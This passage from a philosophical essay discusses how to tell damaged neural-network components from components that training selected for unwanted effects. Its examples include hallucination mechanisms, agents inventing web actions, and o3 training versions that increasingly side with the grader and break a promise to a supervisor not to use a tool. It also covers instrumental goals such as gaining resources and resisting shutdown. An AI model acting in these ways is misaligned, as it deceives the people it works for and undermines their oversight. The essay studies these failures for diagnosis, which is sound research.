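Neurons whose weights are set by hand can have a function before they process any images. The OpenAI team that studied curve detectors built the same algorithm by hand into a fresh network, choosing weights so that certain neurons would respond to curves. Those neurons had a function from the start because the designers' intentions applied to the individual parts as well as to the whole program. If a typing mistake reversed the sign of one neuron's weights, that neuron would fail by the design-based standard even though it had never worked. Floridi and colleagues would blame the person who typed the weights, since every copy would do exactly what the file specifies. But an engineer could still check the neuron against the designers' plan for it, which is not possible for an untrained embedding.

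## Using the distinction to diagnose misalignment

If a typing mistake reverses the sign of a hand-set weight, an engineer can repair the neuron by changing the sign back. The background component of the cow and camel classifier cannot be repaired this way, because its weight is the one training gave it. A backup copy contains the same weight, and retraining on the same thousand photographs would produce it again. To stop the classifier from labelling cows on beaches as camels, the engineers have to change the photographs or the loss.

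When a model is misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend, the fix depends on whether a component has broken or is doing what training rewarded. Suppose a language model starts making false promises to users. If a memory error damaged a component that used to prevent this, the developers can restore the component. If training rewarded the false promises, the behaviour is likely to return whenever they train on the same reward again, even if they have deleted the components responsible.

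### Telling damage from bad training

Four tests help to distinguish these cases.

| Test | If a part is damaged | If a sound part was selected for the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Restore an earlier version and repeat the training** | the failure stays away | the failure comes back |
| **Retrain from other random starts** | few or no runs have the failure | most runs have it |
| **Retrain with and without a suspect correlation** | the failure is absent both times | the failure appears only with the correlation |
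| **Remove the part and measure the training loss** | the loss falls or stays the same | the loss rises |

Restoring an earlier version of a model is not enough to diagnose misalignment. OpenAI's researchers could remove the explicit text by going back to the weights from before the run with the flipped reward, even though the model's components had done what that reward selected them for. Only repeating the run with the same code would have shown that the training was to blame.

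Retraining from different random starts shows whether a failure was an accident of one run. If such an accident happens in one run in ten, the chance of seeing it in all five new runs is one in 100,000. Five failures would therefore point to something the runs have in common, such as the objective, the data or a bug in the training code. Researchers use similar reasoning when they check whether separately trained networks make the same mistake on an adversarial example.

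Before engineers can test a correlation, they have to guess which one caused the mistake. The classifier's mistake on the beach disappears when the backgrounds are balanced, which confirms that the link between sand and camels caused it.

Removing the background component also corrects the beach photograph, but it raises the average loss on the training photographs from 0.12 to 0.33, so the component was helping with the training objective. Removing the corrupted name mover from GPT-2 small should lower the training loss, because its enormous output disrupts everything after it. Removing the snow component would not change the training loss, since no training photograph contains snow. The test can mislead if a damaged component still helps somewhat, or if backup components hide the effect of removing a sound one. Engineers also have to use the objective of the training stage that shaped the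 component.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses how much such evidence can establish, using a model's refusals of harmful requests as an example. If changing some activations changes how often the model refuses, those activations matter for the prompts tested. This does not show that they are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against new ways of tricking the model. For similar reasons, editing a finished model cannot show what would happen if engineers changed its training. Retraining the model is the direct way to find out.

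### Steady and scattered errors

A much less expensive test is to give the same model the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this at least 30 times per question for most of their experiments. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

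Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question that were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but more erratic on the hardest, though the evidence for the latter was less clear. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

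These results help in choosing a remedy, because averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. Suppose the squared bias is 0.2 and the variance is 0.3. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 0.03, so the error falls from 0.5 to 0.23, but no amount of averaging will bring it below 0.2. Averaging is also impractical when a model takes actions that cannot be undone.

The test is weak evidence of whether a part malfunctions. A damaged weight stays the same from one attempt to the next, so damage can cause consistent errors, and errors can vary even when every component works properly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. If we measure error by squared distance, a model that picks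 one of the 364 wrong dates at random each time has about half of its error from variance. But if we score only whether it guesses or admits ignorance, it makes the same mistake every time, and the variance is zero.

Hägele and colleagues also suggest dividing bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what the designers intended. The second part is close to the case of a component that works properly but was selected for the wrong effect. They believe this second part was negligible in their tasks, so their results cannot show how common such failures are. They worry that it would dominate in more capable models if developers specify objectives badly.

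It can also be hard to decide which part an error belongs to. For the agent that ran past the coin, the answer depends on whether the training objective was the general rule or only the rewards the agent received.

### Confident false answers

Language models often hallucinate, meaning they state falsehoods as if they were facts. Researchers traced some of the components involved in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. A group of "can't answer" components promotes replies such as an apology for not knowing. These components are active by default when the model replies to a user, but detectors for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model therefore answers "Basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the detectors, the model named a seemingly random sport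 for Batkin instead.

The same mechanism can produce a false answer without any such interference. A user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The detectors for familiar names were weakly active. When the researchers strongly suppressed them, the model declined to answer.

The evidence does not point to a malfunction behind this apparent misfire. The "can't answer" components could still produce a refusal once the detectors stopped suppressing them. The detectors responded to a familiar name, and Karpathy's name is familiar. During training, a familiar name was probably a good sign that the model knew the answer, as sand was of a camel. On Millikan's account, a Normal condition was missing because the model recognised the name without knowing the papers. The evidence is incomplete, though, since the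 experiments needed changes much stronger than the activations that normally occur.

Restoring an earlier version of the model would probably not help. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions for known and unknown names in a model that had only been pretrained. The same directions affected refusals in the chat version, so fine-tuning seems to have given an existing mechanism a new use. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to reliably predict its false answers, and that these neurons were already predictive after pretraining. This is evidence against damage during fine-tuning, but it does not mean that the neurons are *for* giving false answers. When Gao and colleagues intervened on them, they found a link to over-compliance, a tendency to go along with requests too readily.

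The detectors do not explain why training leaves models so willing to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that one reason is how developers score them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

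p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, usual scoring | Expected score, 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 365** | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| **60%** | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| **90%** | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A test can shape a model's components only if developers train on similar scores or use the test to choose which models to keep. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy under the usual scoring, but this doesn't establish that the scoring produced a particular component. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route. People who rate answers often prefer confident ones, so reward models trained on their ratings can score a plausible invention higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

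The detector and scoring explanations are compatible because they account for different facts. The detectors help to explain why Claude invented an answer about Karpathy but admitted ignorance about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Scoring alone cannot explain this difference, since the same trained model answered both questions. But incentives common to their training might explain why ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama all gave wrong titles for Kalai's dissertation, which one model's detectors cannot explain.

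Developers could test the combined explanation by training one copy of a model with the usual scoring and another with penalties for wrong answers. If scoring matters, a weakly active detector should suppress refusals less in the second copy. Suppressing the detectors would be a poor remedy. When researchers did this for the question about Michael Jordan, Claude sometimes stopped giving the right answer. Further training with the usual scoring might also lead the model to guess again through another mechanism.

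Some false answers come from a missing ability, which is not a malfunction. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time. A related model, R1, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. V3 therefore seems to have lacked the ability to count the letters.

Repair may also have limits. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be much less useful, but the example shows that a model can avoid making things up without knowing everything.

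### Agents that invent buttons

Language models can also make errors in their actions, not only in their answers. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, they gave it a list of the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. When looking for a used car, for example, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist.

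They strengthened some components and weakened others to find the ones responsible. The best combination corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Adding a direction to the model's activations worked far better, correcting 85% and spoiling 7%. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invented ones would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. But the direction lost much of its effect when they changed the format of the list, so it was not simply a general signal for invented actions.

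The results give some evidence against damage to a single part. When the researchers made one layer's output ten times stronger, the model produced a meaningless string of characters. Its ordinary mistakes, such as "Search make, model, or keyword", would have made sense on many other websites. This suggests that working components were following a strategy that did not suit the page. However, the researchers did not retrain the model or measure how these components affected its training loss, so we don't know whether training selected them for such strategies. The successful correction does not settle this either, because a correction can work without revealing what caused the mistakes.

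### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model might learn to do whatever the program that scores it (the grader) seems to reward, even when its developers want something else. This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a way to separate the two. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each set put the grader and the leaders in conflict because a model that learns only what the grader rewards might infer that everyone else wants it too.

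The tests used versions saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
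| **Late** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. The later versions sided with the grader more, on average, across 14 sets of tasks. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leaders, so they had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed the model in other ways.

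We would expect the trend if training selected components for tracking the grader, since tracking it would help to earn reward in almost any task. But the trend could also come from a trait that spread alongside successful ones, and a test of behaviour cannot identify a component. The paper mentions more direct evidence from another model, Claude Fable 5. When researchers steered its activations against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is a version of the removal test, and it suggests that the representation was helping the model earn reward at the time.

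A component that tracks the grader would be working correctly by the standard of the training objective, but changing the data might not remove it. Engineers can separate sand from camels in the classifier's training data by adding photographs of cows on sand, but they cannot separate reward from the grader's judgement this way, because that judgement determines the reward. A model that predicts the grader accurately will do well on any new tasks they add. A better grader would improve the model's behaviour during grading, but might leave the underlying strategy intact.

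### Goals that are useful for almost anything

Some worrying behaviour might serve many different goals. Whatever an AI system's goal is, the system may be better able to achieve it with more resources and if nobody shuts it down. Researchers call aims such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown instrumental goals. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that we should treat them as features to manage rather than failures that engineers can eliminate.

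Fourie uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, on which something is necessary if an end is to be achieved. For example, a saw has to be hard if it is to cut wood. AI systems are artefacts, so their ends come from design, training and use. If a system has such an end and enough time to pursue it, some instrumental goals follow from the end itself. Fourie allows that similar behaviour can arise by chance, when training, users' requests and the surrounding software interact in ways nobody planned.

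Fourie is right that seeking resources need not involve a malfunction, but that does not show that engineers cannot eliminate it. The gas range that scorched floors had no faulty part, yet its makers could have added a heat shield. What is hypothetically necessary also depends on the goal, so developers may be able to change it by rewarding a system for finishing with few resources or for stopping when told to.

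The usefulness of a goal also does not show that training selected anything for pursuing it. If nobody tried to shut a system down during training, it could not have been rewarded for resisting shutdown. A component that later made it resist might be a side effect of something else that training favoured. Retraining with different goals and random starts would help to distinguish Fourie's two cases, because a tendency that follows from having almost any goal should appear much more consistently than one that arises by chance.

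### Whether engineers need the word "malfunction"

Davies would probably object that the tests only identify causes. An engineer can use them to find out which component produced an answer, what shaped it and what would change it. On this view, saying that the component is malfunctioning adds only that someone dislikes the result.

On the selected-effect account, whether a component is malfunctioning does not depend on whether we want what it does. An unwanted component can malfunction, and the sand detector counts as working properly. Our wishes only affect whether we would repair a component.

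A more practical reply to Davies is that the label lets us predict whether a failure will recur and what will fix it. We can test this with two classifiers that have identical weights, including a background weight of 2.94. The first learned this weight from the original thousand photographs. The second learned a weight of 0 from balanced photographs, but a faulty disk then changed it to 2.94. Both give the cow on the beach a probability of 0.32, and we couldn't tell them apart by examining their present weights or behaviour.

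If the engineers retrain each classifier on its own photographs, the first will again give the cow a probability of 0.32, while the second will give it 0.90. Restoring the last version saved before the disk error would also fix the second classifier, but the first has no sound version to restore. Engineers who call only the second classifier's background weight defective will therefore predict these results correctly, which they could not do from the classifiers' current causal properties alone.

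Davies could accept this result, because the past also consists of causal facts. An engineer who knew about the photographs and the disk could make the same predictions without the word "malfunction". The example shows that engineers need the history, but not that they need a normative word for it. The word is still a convenient summary when it is accurate, much as a diagnosis of "infection" helps a doctor decide which treatments to consider before the laboratory has identified the bacterium.

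The summary is not always reliable. The curve detector that died after an oversized training step was malfunctioning, but training again with the same step size might kill other detectors. A network can have blind spots without any malfunctioning part, yet retraining can replace them with different ones. In both cases, recurrence depends on whether the cause is part of the training process or came from outside it. The label often works because damage usually comes from outside. For the model that sides with its grader, the label correctly implies that the behaviour may return after retraining, but the usual remedy of changing the data may not work.
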